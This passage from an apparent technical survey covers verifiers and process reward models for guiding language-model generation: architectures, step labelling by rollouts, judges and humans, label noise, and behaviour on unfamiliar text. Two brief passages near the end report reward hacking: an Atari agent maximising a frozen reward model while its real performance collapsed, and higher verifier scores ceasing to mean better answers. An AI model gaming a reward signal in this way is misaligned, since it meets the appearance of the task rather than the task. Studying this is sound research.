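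Computing $z_t$ once is enough to score every candidate. The scores measure how well a token fits the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets before the user's question. The program adds them to the generator's raw scores for its most likely tokens and picks the token with the highest total. On a benchmark of such instructions, another language model rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers 4.32 out of 5 with guidance and 3.91 without it. The best competing method got 4.18. For this generator, the network's three attention matrices alone have about 50 million parameters. The full method also compares the generator's predictions with and without the system prompt, which takes a second generator pass per token.

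Most small networks score a whole step at a time. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one with fewer than 10 million parameters. One version takes the hidden states from all layers for every token in the step, passes them through a few transformer layers, averages over the tokens and outputs a probability that the step is correct. Another version uses attention weights and the generator's raw output scores instead. Both versions estimate the step's correctness rather than its value.

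Ni and colleagues compared the network with text-reading verifiers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using Qwen3-8B as the generator. They measured how well each verifier picked out wrong steps, on a scale where scoring steps at random gets about 0.28 and a perfect verifier gets 1. In mathematics, a network trained on the generator's own judgements of its steps got 0.498, and the best large verifier got 0.514. On planning and general knowledge, which neither had trained on, the small network did better, with 0.667 against 0.595.

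The program also used the scores during generation, keeping the five best prefixes, extending each with five candidate steps and keeping the best five of the resulting 25. Averaged over seven sets of problems, final accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 76.6% with four versions of the small network, and was 70.7% and 71.6% with two large verifiers. The best small version was clearly more accurate than both large verifiers, but the worst was less accurate than either, so the choice of inputs and training labels matters a great deal. The small network ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the large verifiers.

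A larger network than Botta and colleagues' linear layer seems to help. The step-scoring network did better than a linear layer and a transformer that each scored single tokens, though the win over the transformer suggests that some of the gain may come from judging whole steps. Small and large verifiers also seem to catch partly different errors, since combining their scores with a simple formula found wrong steps better than either score alone on all three mathematics sets. Like Botta and colleagues' verifier, the small network is tied to its generator, but training a new one took only four GPU-hours.

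*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested whether hidden states are a better input than text. Its verifiers ranked finished solutions, so they are outcome verifiers, but the comparison is informative for process verifiers too. The generator, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight solutions to each school mathematics problem. A verifier with 2.1 million parameters that read the hidden state at the end of each step picked a correct solution for 86.3% of the problems. A verifier with 2.6 million parameters that read the text did so for 82.2%. Given one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, the hidden-state verifier ranked them in the right order 71% of the time, while the text verifier did so only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

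This comparison favours hidden states because the text verifier had to learn language from scratch, while the other verifier could use what the generator had already learned. The result does not show that hidden states work better than text when the verifier is itself a pretrained language model. On the harder benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a text-reading verifier with over 7 billion parameters, still did better. Making the small network even smaller had little effect on its performance. With 0.4 million parameters, it picked a correct solution for 85.8% of the school problems.

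Li and Zhu also found that exploratory reasoning can make a verifier less accurate. Some generators write a long passage of such reasoning before the answer. When the generator was Qwen3-4B in this mode, a verifier that read all the steps ranked pairs correctly 67% of the time, compared with 88% for one that read only the part after the exploration. Li and Zhu suggest that the generator may follow a wrong hypothesis for a while and later drop it, so its hidden state reflects the current line of thought better than the eventual answer. This is a problem for process verifiers, which have to score the text while the exploration is still under way.

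Comparing solutions can make a verifier more accurate. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) places a single transformer layer over the hidden states of all the solutions that a generator is writing in parallel. When a solution reaches a word such as "Wait", the program opens a side branch to prompt for the solution's current answer, and the verifier scores that answer, taking the other solutions into account. Generation stops as soon as one score passes a threshold. The system matched the peak accuracy of verifiers that score each solution separately, with less than half the waiting time.

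### An adapter that can be switched off

A verifier can also use a low-rank adapter to change how the generator's layers process the text without altering the generator. The adapter is a set of small matrices whose products the program adds to the frozen weights. The model acts as a verifier when the adapter is on and is exactly the original generator when it is off.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* uses this design with LLaDA-8B. A diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over many passes, here in blocks of 32 tokens. The adapter and a two-layer scoring network together have about 1% as many parameters as the generator. After each block, the model runs once with the adapter on, over the prompt, the finished blocks and the remaining blanks. The program averages the final hidden states over all positions in the answer,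 and the scoring network turns the average into a number between 0 and 1.

Writing a block takes 16 passes, so checking it once adds about 6% to the computation. With a generator that writes one token at a time, scoring every token would roughly double the computation, because the adapter changes the hidden states and the verifier could not reuse the ones the generator had already computed. The design would still save memory, because the generator and verifier share one set of large weights.

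On five benchmarks of mathematics and code, the guidance raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Base from 35.3% to 43.4%. It took 1.9 to 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary generation, and most of the increase came from rewriting blocks. The same verifiers also raised the average accuracy of the version without fine-tuning from 29.3% to 38.0%. A verifier can therefore still work after some changes to the generator's weights, at least when the two versions are closely related.

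### A separate language model with a scoring head

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier in 2021 as a complete second language model. They used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and by default the verifier was as large as the generator. It started as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. To get a score, they reserved one token in the vocabulary and learned two numbers that rescale and shift the model's raw output for that token. The rest of the model kept training to predict text, which improved the verifier.

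This verifier outputs a score after every token. Cobbe and colleagues compared it with a version that gives a single score at the end. The token-by-token version learned more slowly at first but eventually did better, while the single-score version soon began to overfit. Scoring every token may have pushed the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. But dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, brought the single-score version to a similar level, so the advantage seems to come mainly from less overfitting.

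Cobbe and colleagues show one correct solution in which the score starts out uncertain and rises as the solution progresses. They attribute this to the many wrong solutions in the training data. A value should also behave this way, since it starts at the generator's average success rate.

With the full training set and 100 candidates per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. With small training sets, the verifier brought no benefit. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. This must be partly because a verifier can only choose a correct solution if the generator has written one. Cobbe and colleagues also suspect that their verifiers often relied on coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

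Their results for larger numbers of candidates support that suspicion. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. They attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer helped. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

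A verifier of this size needs about as much arithmetic to read a token as the generator needs to write one. Reading a finished solution is still faster than writing it, because the verifier can process all the tokens in parallel. When it scores a solution step by step, it can store its computations for the earlier tokens and process only the new ones. It reads only text, so it doesn't need access to the generator's hidden states.

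*Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (Bitan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model as the verifier and gives it the generator's hidden states as input. The frozen generator, LLaMA-3.3-70B, translates programs between systems for parallel computing. Before writing any code, it runs 12 steps in which its last hidden state is fed back in as the next input. These steps produce no text, so an ordinary text verifier could not score them. The verifier is Qwen-Coder-7B with a scoring head. The generator's hidden states have 8,192 numbers and the verifier takes 3,584, so a small trained adapter converts the states to the smaller size. Unlike the low-rank adapter, it does not modify the generator's layers. At each step, the system adds random noise to the current state to make seven variants, the verifier scores these and the original, and the generator continues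 from the state with the best score.

On 76 translation tasks, this guidance raised the share of programs that compiled, ran and passed every check from 32.9% to 42.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 3.1 to 15.8 points. Choosing among the variants at random lowered the share to 27.3%, so the noise alone does harm. In a separate test, the verifier found the best candidate only 36% of the time, compared with 32% for random choice, but it chose one at least as good as the original 79% of the time, compared with 67% for random choice. The verifier seems to help mainly by avoiding bad variants. Even if it rereads the whole path to score every candidate, it processes only 624 hidden states per task. Based on parameter counts, that takes about as much arithmetic as 60 to 70 tokens from the generator.

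### A verifier that writes out its judgement

A generative verifier writes text before it gives a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that writes a critique of a step and then scores the step based on that critique. *PRISM* (2026) instructs a language model, without training it, to audit each step by writing a brief note that ends with a score of +1, 0 or −1. The program uses only the scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) instead trains models on about 63,000 verification examples to label each step as correct or incorrect.

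Both methods judge steps with access to the whole solution. *PRISM* includes the proposed final answer in the input, and the training examples for *ScalePRM* come from complete solution attempts. A verifier that guides generation has to judge a step before the rest of the solution is written, so good results on finished solutions may not carry over to unfinished ones.

Writing out a judgement takes a lot of compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts N(1 + M) long chains of reasoning when a generative verifier checks each of N solutions M times, or 80 chains for 16 solutions with four checks each. A verifier that outputs a number directly needs only the 16 solutions and one quick reading of each.

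The extra time and tokens that a generative verifier needs vary widely between measurements. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists one comparison in which the generative model took about five times as long as the other model, and another in which it wrote about 900 tokens where the other wrote one. Kim and colleagues report that choosing among 16 solutions took 0.006 seconds with their single transformer layer and about 130 seconds with a generative verifier. At 900 tokens per judgement, checking a ten-step solution after every step would take 9,000 verifier tokens, which may well be longer than the solution. The survey recommends a cascade, in which a verifier that needs little compute filters most candidates and a generative one examines only those that are uncertain, important or ranked near the top.

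## How unfinished outputs are labelled and what the verifier is trained to predict

A trained verifier learns from examples that pair a prefix with a label. One way to label a prefix is to have a program, a person or a stronger model check it for mistakes, which gives a label for step correctness. The other is to look at how outputs that begin with the prefix turn out, which gives a label for its value, the generator's average final reward from that prefix.

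### Finding the first mistake

Where formal rules define a mistake, a program can check for it, as the parser did in the bracket experiment by Botta and colleagues. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning. Each solution is a chain of symbolic steps, and each step includes its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion. Some chains contain an error, and each step is labelled according to whether it is valid given the steps before it. The verifier reads the goal, the earlier steps and the current step, and learns to answer with one of two label words. These labels take almost no work to produce, but they are available only for reasoning that can be checked against formal rules.

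For ordinary mathematics, Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps. Annotators labelled a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to check, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They labelled every other step negative. They knew the right final answer but saw no worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one route. For the main phase, the researchers accepted only people who agreed with their own labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000 after removing quality-control items and steps that annotators had been unable to judge.

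In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, annotators rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution. The solution then continued from a randomly selected positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Annotators could write their own step only if all the alternatives were negative. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Later, annotators rated complete solutions step by step and stopped at the first negative step, so the steps after it have no labels.

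A label of this kind amounts to the position of the first error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training objective as maximising the likelihood of that position. Let $p_t$ be the verifier's probability that step $t$ is correct, given that the earlier steps are. The probability that the first error is at step $j$ is then

$$P(\text{first error at } j)=(1-p_j)\prod_{t<j}p_t.$$

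Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product. This loss is a sum of ordinary classification losses, with the target "correct" for every step before $j$ and "wrong" for step $j$.

A stronger language model can replace the annotators as judge, but the verifier then learns the judge's mistakes too. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns systems that search documents before answering, uses QwQ-32B as the judge. The research team labelled 50 of the trajectories by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps. In an audit with a frontier model, agreement depended heavily on the type of step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of that audit, but they are most of what a process verifier scores in mathematics.

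Lightman and colleagues also used a model as the judge, because human labelling would have been too expensive for the comparison they wanted to make. Their largest verifier labelled solutions for training a series of smaller ones. The smaller verifiers were trained on the same solutions with one of three kinds of label: the judge's assessment of each step, its assessment of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. Whole-solution labels came second, probably because checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach it by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage of step labels by noting that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking another one as wrong adds little information unless the label also shows where the error is.

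### Copying the final label to every prefix

When labels come from the final outcome, nobody has to check the individual steps. For FUDGE, Yang and Klein turned every prefix of a finished text into a training example with the finished text's label. If a 20-token sentence is formal, its first token, its first two tokens and so on are all labelled formal. Cobbe and colleagues trained their token-by-token verifier the same way.

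For the couplets, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from their generator, GPT2-Medium. They took passages of roughly 10 to 30 syllables, cut up to ten syllables off the end, and trained the classifiers to predict properties of the full passage from what remained. The samples contained almost no correct couplets, but metre, rhyme and sentence ending each had a separate classifier, which could learn from passages with that property even if they lacked the other two. Guiding the generator with all three classifiers produced the 44% success rate, compared with 21% for fine-tuning it on similar data.

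The same method worked for topics, using a classifier that predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text. Human raters judged 78% of the guided texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the unguided ones. The gain in translation was smaller. With a translation model already tuned to the conversational material, guidance raised average formality from 0.41 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match with reference translations stayed about the same (22.2 with guidance, 22.0 without). Rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97 but cut the match to 9.6, because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

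Copying looks like a crude way to label a prefix. If a solution is flawless for nine steps and fails at the tenth, all ten prefixes get the label "wrong". But other samples that begin in the same way may succeed. Suppose a prefix occurs in ten sampled solutions, of which three are correct. The verifier has to give one score $v$ for three labels of 1 and seven of 0, and the squared error is smallest at 0.3. In general, for a prefix with value $V$,

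$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-r)^2\,\big|\,x_{\le i}\big]=(v-V)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x_{\le i}).$$

The variance does not depend on the score, so the best score is $V$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same optimum when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its average is

$$-V\log v-(1-V)\log(1-v),$$

and the derivative is zero at $v=V$. Rohatgi and colleagues write the training problem in the squared-error form and note that it leads to the true value only with enough data and a model capable of representing that value. In practice, limited data, imperfect optimisation and limited models all leave errors.

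Long prefixes almost never repeat word for word, so the verifier has to learn from similar ones. A 500-token solution gives 500 labelled prefixes, but they all share one outcome, so they provide less information than 500 independent labels would.

For this argument to hold, the frozen generator must also have written the training texts. Yang and Klein's formality classifier was trained on a separate collection of English sentences, so its scores reflect how those sentences tend to continue and only approximate the values for the translation model.

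Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, supplement copied labels with the generator's token probabilities. A prefix's value is an average over its continuations, so a likely next token can change it only a little. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the generator gives the token a probability of 0.9, the values before and after it can differ by at most 0.1. They therefore add a loss that pulls the scores of neighbouring prefixes together, more strongly when the token between them is likely. With 40,000 training samples, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two responses, from 73.0% to 75.8%. RewardBench only tests scores for whole responses, so the gain may not carry over to prefixes.

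*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also uses outcomes to train a verifier of step correctness. It assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is, and learns which step best explains a wrong outcome. Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning break this assumption. When flawed solutions labelled "correct" replaced 20% of the correct ones in the training data, the average score on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step, fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

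### What several rollouts cost and how noisy they are

A copied label is in effect a single rollout, since the rest of the sampled output is one completion of the prefix by the generator. Developers can get a better estimate for each prefix by sampling more completions. They cut a solution after each step, let a model complete it N times, and count the K completions that reach the right answer. K/N is an unbiased estimate of the value if the frozen generator writes the completions. It can serve as a soft label, with squared error or cross-entropy as the loss. Many developers convert it into a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

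The compute needed for rollouts grows quickly. Eight rollouts after each of ten steps make 80 per response. Later rollouts are shorter because less remains to be written. If all steps are equally long, the 80 rollouts contain about as many tokens as 36 complete responses. Zhang and colleagues built a training set of 3 million examples with eight rollouts per step. At ten steps per example, that would mean up to 240 million rollouts.

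Eight rollouts still give a rough estimate. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$, which for a true success rate of 0.5 is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.125 with 16. Halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts. The hard label behaves differently, because it is positive with probability $1-(1-V)^N$:

| True success rate | Standard deviation of K/N, 8 rollouts | Standard deviation of K/N, 16 rollouts | Chance of the label "good", 8 rollouts | Chance of the label "good", 16 rollouts |
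|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.115 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.125 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

More rollouts make K/N more accurate, but they also make a prefix more likely to get a hard label of "good". With enough rollouts, every prefix that the generator could complete correctly gets that label. A verifier trained on hard labels therefore learns the percentages in the last two columns instead of the success rates. This matters if a program uses the verifier's scores as weights. A prefix with a value of 0.5 should get five times the weight of one with 0.1, but with hard labels from eight rollouts it gets less than twice as much.

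Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend the lenient rule. When they required a higher share of successful rollouts for a positive label, their verifiers became worse both at choosing among eight finished solutions and at finding errors. Hard and soft labels did about equally well on the unfiltered 3 million examples, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests after they filtered out half the data as unreliable. They argue that a correct step should score 1, and that a soft label of 0.4 for a correct step on a difficult problem blurs the difference between right and wrong. This is a good reason to prefer hard labels for a verifier of step correctness, but it does not apply to a verifier meant to predict the value.

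*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) instead labels a step good if the success rate after it is high enough relative to the rate before it. For the first step, or a step after a prefix from which no rollout succeeded, the success rate after the step must be at least 0.5. Human reviewers changed 46 of 450 step labels (10.2%). The reviewers were correcting existing labels, so they may have agreed with more of them than if they had labelled the steps from scratch.

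### When the generator recovers from a wrong step

More rollouts reduce random noise in the labels, but some errors remain however many rollouts there are. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each of the two main kinds. In the first, a step treats 481 as a prime number, although it is 13 × 37. A verifier trained on rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. During labelling, the model that completes a prefix can correct such a mistake, and the wrong step then gets credit for the right answer. In the second, a step correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, but the same verifier gave it only 40.3. Correct steps can get low labels because the completing model often fails later.

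Rollout labels often place the first error too early or too late. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human labels on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. With eight rollouts per step, the labels misplaced the first error in 56.2% of solutions when Llama-3.1-8B generated the rollouts, and in 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. The labels placed the error too early mostly on questions that the model generating the rollouts seldom solved. Labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was better than Llama-3.1-8B at correcting itself, placed the error too late mainly on questions that it usually solved.

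The labels also change with the completing model, and a larger model is not always better. Xie and colleagues compared labels produced with seven completing models to the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, and found agreement on 61% to 67% of steps. A model specialized for mathematics with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%.

Xie and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw, because whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it. But for guiding a frozen generator, some of the labels they call noise are right. If the generator nearly always corrects its claim about 481, the prefix has a high value, and a program meant to sample from the target distribution should usually keep it. Since the label depends on which model completes the prefix, there is reason to use the frozen generator itself for the rollouts,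 but developers often use a different model. For one of their datasets, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct to complete solutions from the older Qwen2-Math-Instruct, so the labels describe the newer model's chances of success.

### Rollouts, judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rollout and human labels with labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked the same 860,000 examples that had rollout labels. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, how often the verifier finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a fully correct one, so a verifier has to do well on both to score high.

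| Labels | Examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench, school problems | ProcessBench, hardest problems | ProcessBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels were the best of the three for finding errors in school problems and by far the worst on the hardest set. The verifier trained on them passed only 54% of the fully correct solutions in that set, compared with 95% for the one trained on judge labels. This fits the second kind of error, because the completing model often fails on hard problems even from a correct prefix, so the verifier learns to score correct steps too low.

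The ranking by best-of-8 accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by average ProcessBench score. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, but Zhang and colleagues give a convincing reason why the two rankings can differ. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, and generators often reach the right answer through a wrong step, especially on hard problems. Best-of-8 doesn't penalize a verifier that misses the wrong step, but it can penalize one that detects it, because that verifier gives a lower score to a solution that the test counts as correct.

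ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of rollout labels, located the incorrect step in an average of 3.8% of them, while the one trained on human labels did so in 38.2%. Four of the public verifiers that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the final answer, so these process verifiers behaved largely like outcome verifiers.

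The right way to combine step scores into one score for the solution depends on what the scores estimate. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Values should not be multiplied, because each one is already the probability that the finished solution will be correct. Suppose the values after four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Their product is 0.24, but the last value means that the solution is certainly correct. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on rollouts, and that the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on judge or human labels. Their main comparison used the product for all verifiers, and the rollout-trained one still came first in best-of-8, even though the product did not suit it.

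Combining rollouts with a judge improved the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods located the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. A verifier trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. With 1.5 million filtered examples, their final 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, slightly above the score for majority voting.

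### Cleaning rollout labels

Ding and colleagues wanted cleaner labels without a stronger judge. They had the model answer each training question 64 or 128 times and used the share of correct answers as its confidence on that question. For high-confidence questions, they labelled solutions with the right final answer as correct throughout, without rollouts. They used rollouts only on wrong solutions to these questions, because the labels are more reliable where the model is usually right.

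Ding and colleagues adjusted the labels in two ways. First, because rollouts tend to place the first error slightly too late, they gave soft labels to the two steps before the apparent error and counted earlier steps as correct. Second, they computed each soft label by dividing the rollouts' success rate by the model's confidence, meaning how often it solves the question, and capping the result at 1. If half the rollouts succeed on a question that the model solves 80% of the time, the label is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This makes labels from weak and strong models more comparable, but the label is no longer the value of the prefix.

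On ProcessBench, the procedure cut the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using a completing model with only 1.5 billion parameters produced a verifier that scored 56.8, about the same as one trained on human labels, with 6% of the usual rollout compute. Adding examples from two other models raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points, but their baseline of 19.9 is the score of the untrained model prompted to act as a judge. A fairer comparison comes from a test with 100,000 examples in which they also filtered the labels with QwQ-32B. The cleaning raised the ProcessBench score from 52.5 to 60.8 and best-of-8 accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%.

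The verifier with the average score of 59.1 was weaker on hard problems. In the hardest set, it passed only 53% of the fully correct solutions, while one trained on human labels passed 86%. If it were used to reject prefixes during generation, it might discard many correct ones. Ding and colleagues also checked 60 errors, 20 of each type. The verifier caught 15 of the calculation errors, but only 9 of the logical errors and 10 of the misunderstandings of a concept.

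Xie and colleagues handle the two kinds of error separately. To catch recoveries, a language model first checks whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step under evaluation. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. To handle correct steps from which the completing model fails, they train a verifier, use it to score its own training data, and replace each label that differs from the score by more than a threshold. They repeat this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

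With about a million labelled steps, the ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, which is only about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). The relabelling assumes that when the verifier strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by the low noise after the first stage, but in their test about 31% of such labels still disagreed with human ones. The procedure worked anyway, perhaps because the remaining errors were too irregular for the verifier to learn.

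### Predicting a success rate and its reliability

All these remedies push the labels towards step correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the value as the target and adds an estimate of how far to trust it. For each prefix, its verifier, BetaPRM, outputs an expected success rate μ and a concentration κ. Together these define a Beta distribution over success rates between 0 and 1, with standard deviation $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$. For μ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 99.

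Training maximises the probability of the observed count of K successes in N rollouts, averaged over the success rates in the curve:

$$P(K\mid N)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad \alpha=\mu\kappa,\quad \beta=(1-\mu)\kappa,$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. A narrow curve in the right place makes the count likely, and a narrow curve in the wrong place gets a large loss. An extra penalty discourages high concentration when μ is far from K/N.

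Apart from a constant factor and a constant term, cross-entropy on the noisy fraction K/N is the negative log-likelihood of K successes in N independent trials, so it already allows for sampling noise and its optimum is still the value. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that ordinary training treats K/N as if it were the true success rate. The real addition is κ, which is low when counts vary more than chance alone would explain, as happens when two prefixes look alike to the verifier but have success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. With N = 1, the formula reduces to μ or 1 − μ and κ drops out, so learning κ takes at least two rollouts per prefix and copied labels could not train it.

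The training problems combined text and images, and each prefix had 16 rollouts. When the verifiers chose among 16 finished solutions, BetaPRM beat ordinary training by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on which of four pretrained models it started from. Part of this gain may come from the selection rule, since only BetaPRM's scores included a penalty for uncertain steps. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as ordinary training did, with differences between −0.6 and +1.2 points.

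Li and colleagues also used the reliability estimate to allocate computation. They generated solutions in batches and stopped once the best solution's score led by more than the uncertainty in the scores. Otherwise they went back to a low-scoring or uncertain step in a competing solution and sampled new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Replacing the learned reliability with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which any ordinary verifier can supply, gave lower accuracy in all eight comparisons and used more tokens in seven of them.

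## Which outputs the verifier must see in training, and how many

Accurate labels help only with prefixes that resemble those in the training set. In use, a verifier may have to score responses to new kinds of prompts, text from another generator, and prefixes that its own generator would seldom write without guidance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example of such a failure in Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent to get high scores from it. The reward model's scores rose, but the agent's actual performance in the game collapsed.

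### New prompts

The score should mean the same thing on new prompts, but the verifier may have learned patterns that hold only for its training problems. If the generator solved half of those problems, a verifier that predicts value may score the beginning of every solution near 0.5, which is far too high for problems the generator can rarely solve.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a value model that outputs a number directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. It tests both on their training problems, on easier and harder mathematics, and on general science questions. On the training problems, the model that reasons had only a slightly lower mean squared error. Its advantage grew as the problems became less familiar, and on hard competition problems from AIME 2024 its error was less than half the other model's. The extra compute for written reasoning may therefore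 be worthwhile mainly on unfamiliar problems.

### Another generator

Changing the generator changes the text that the verifier reads. If the verifier estimates value, the correct score for a given text can change too. A verifier that scores step correctness doesn't have this problem, but it can still misjudge unfamiliar text.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested how unfamiliar text affects a verifier. They trained three copies of Qwen3-32B to judge whether finished answers to mathematics problems were correct, each on answers from a different model. Each copy became more accurate on validation answers from the same model that had written its training answers. They then used each verifier's judgements as the reward for training a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B. Before this training, the generator averaged 35.2% accuracy on five mathematics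 competitions.

| Source of the verifier's training answers | Generator's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (verifier used without training) | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the generator itself | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |

Training the verifier on another model's answers therefore did not help with the task that mattered, despite the better validation results. The likely explanation is unfamiliar text, since an answer's correctness does not depend on where it came from and all three verifiers thus had the same target. However, the differences are only a few points on small competitions. The experiment also used the verifiers to judge finished answers and train a generator, so it is only indirect evidence about guiding a frozen one.

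*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports a smaller loss when verifiers choose among finished solutions. Process verifiers trained on the outputs of a weaker model, Mistral-MetaMath-7B, still helped DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, though less than they helped the original generator. The loss was larger for outcome verifiers. With another strong generator, the paper reports reward hacking, where selecting for higher scores no longer selects better answers.

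### Value-Guided Search

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value verifier for DeepSeek reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without clearly separated steps. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 solutions from models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They cut each solution at four random places and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write a new ending from each cut. After filtering, they had 2.5 million endings, totaling over 30 billion tokens.

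The value of a prefix depends only on the model that finishes it, so the prefixes can come from any model. Prefixes from larger models make the data more varied, while the labels still describe the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chances of success. Wang and colleagues copy the final label to every token of the new ending, but not to the prefix, because a different model may have written it. They need only one rollout per cut, instead of several after every step.

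The verifier also has 1.5 billion parameters. It predicts whether the finished solution will be correct, wrong or cut off at the length limit, and the probability of "correct" serves as the value. These values are probably slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues dropped every problem on which all 56 endings failed, which removed very hard problems as well as faulty ones. If the model succeeded 1% of the time from every cut in a set of problems, about 43% of those problems would have at least one success and stay in the data, and their observed success rate would average 2.3%.

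The search keeps a set of partial solutions, extends each with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens, and retains the better-scoring half. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their scores. With a budget of 256 solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator averaged 45.7% accuracy on four competitions, compared with 39.7% for a majority vote over 256 unguided solutions and 19.4% for a single solution. Weighting the votes of unguided solutions with the same verifier gave 43.2%, so guiding the generation accounts for less than half of the improvement over majority voting.

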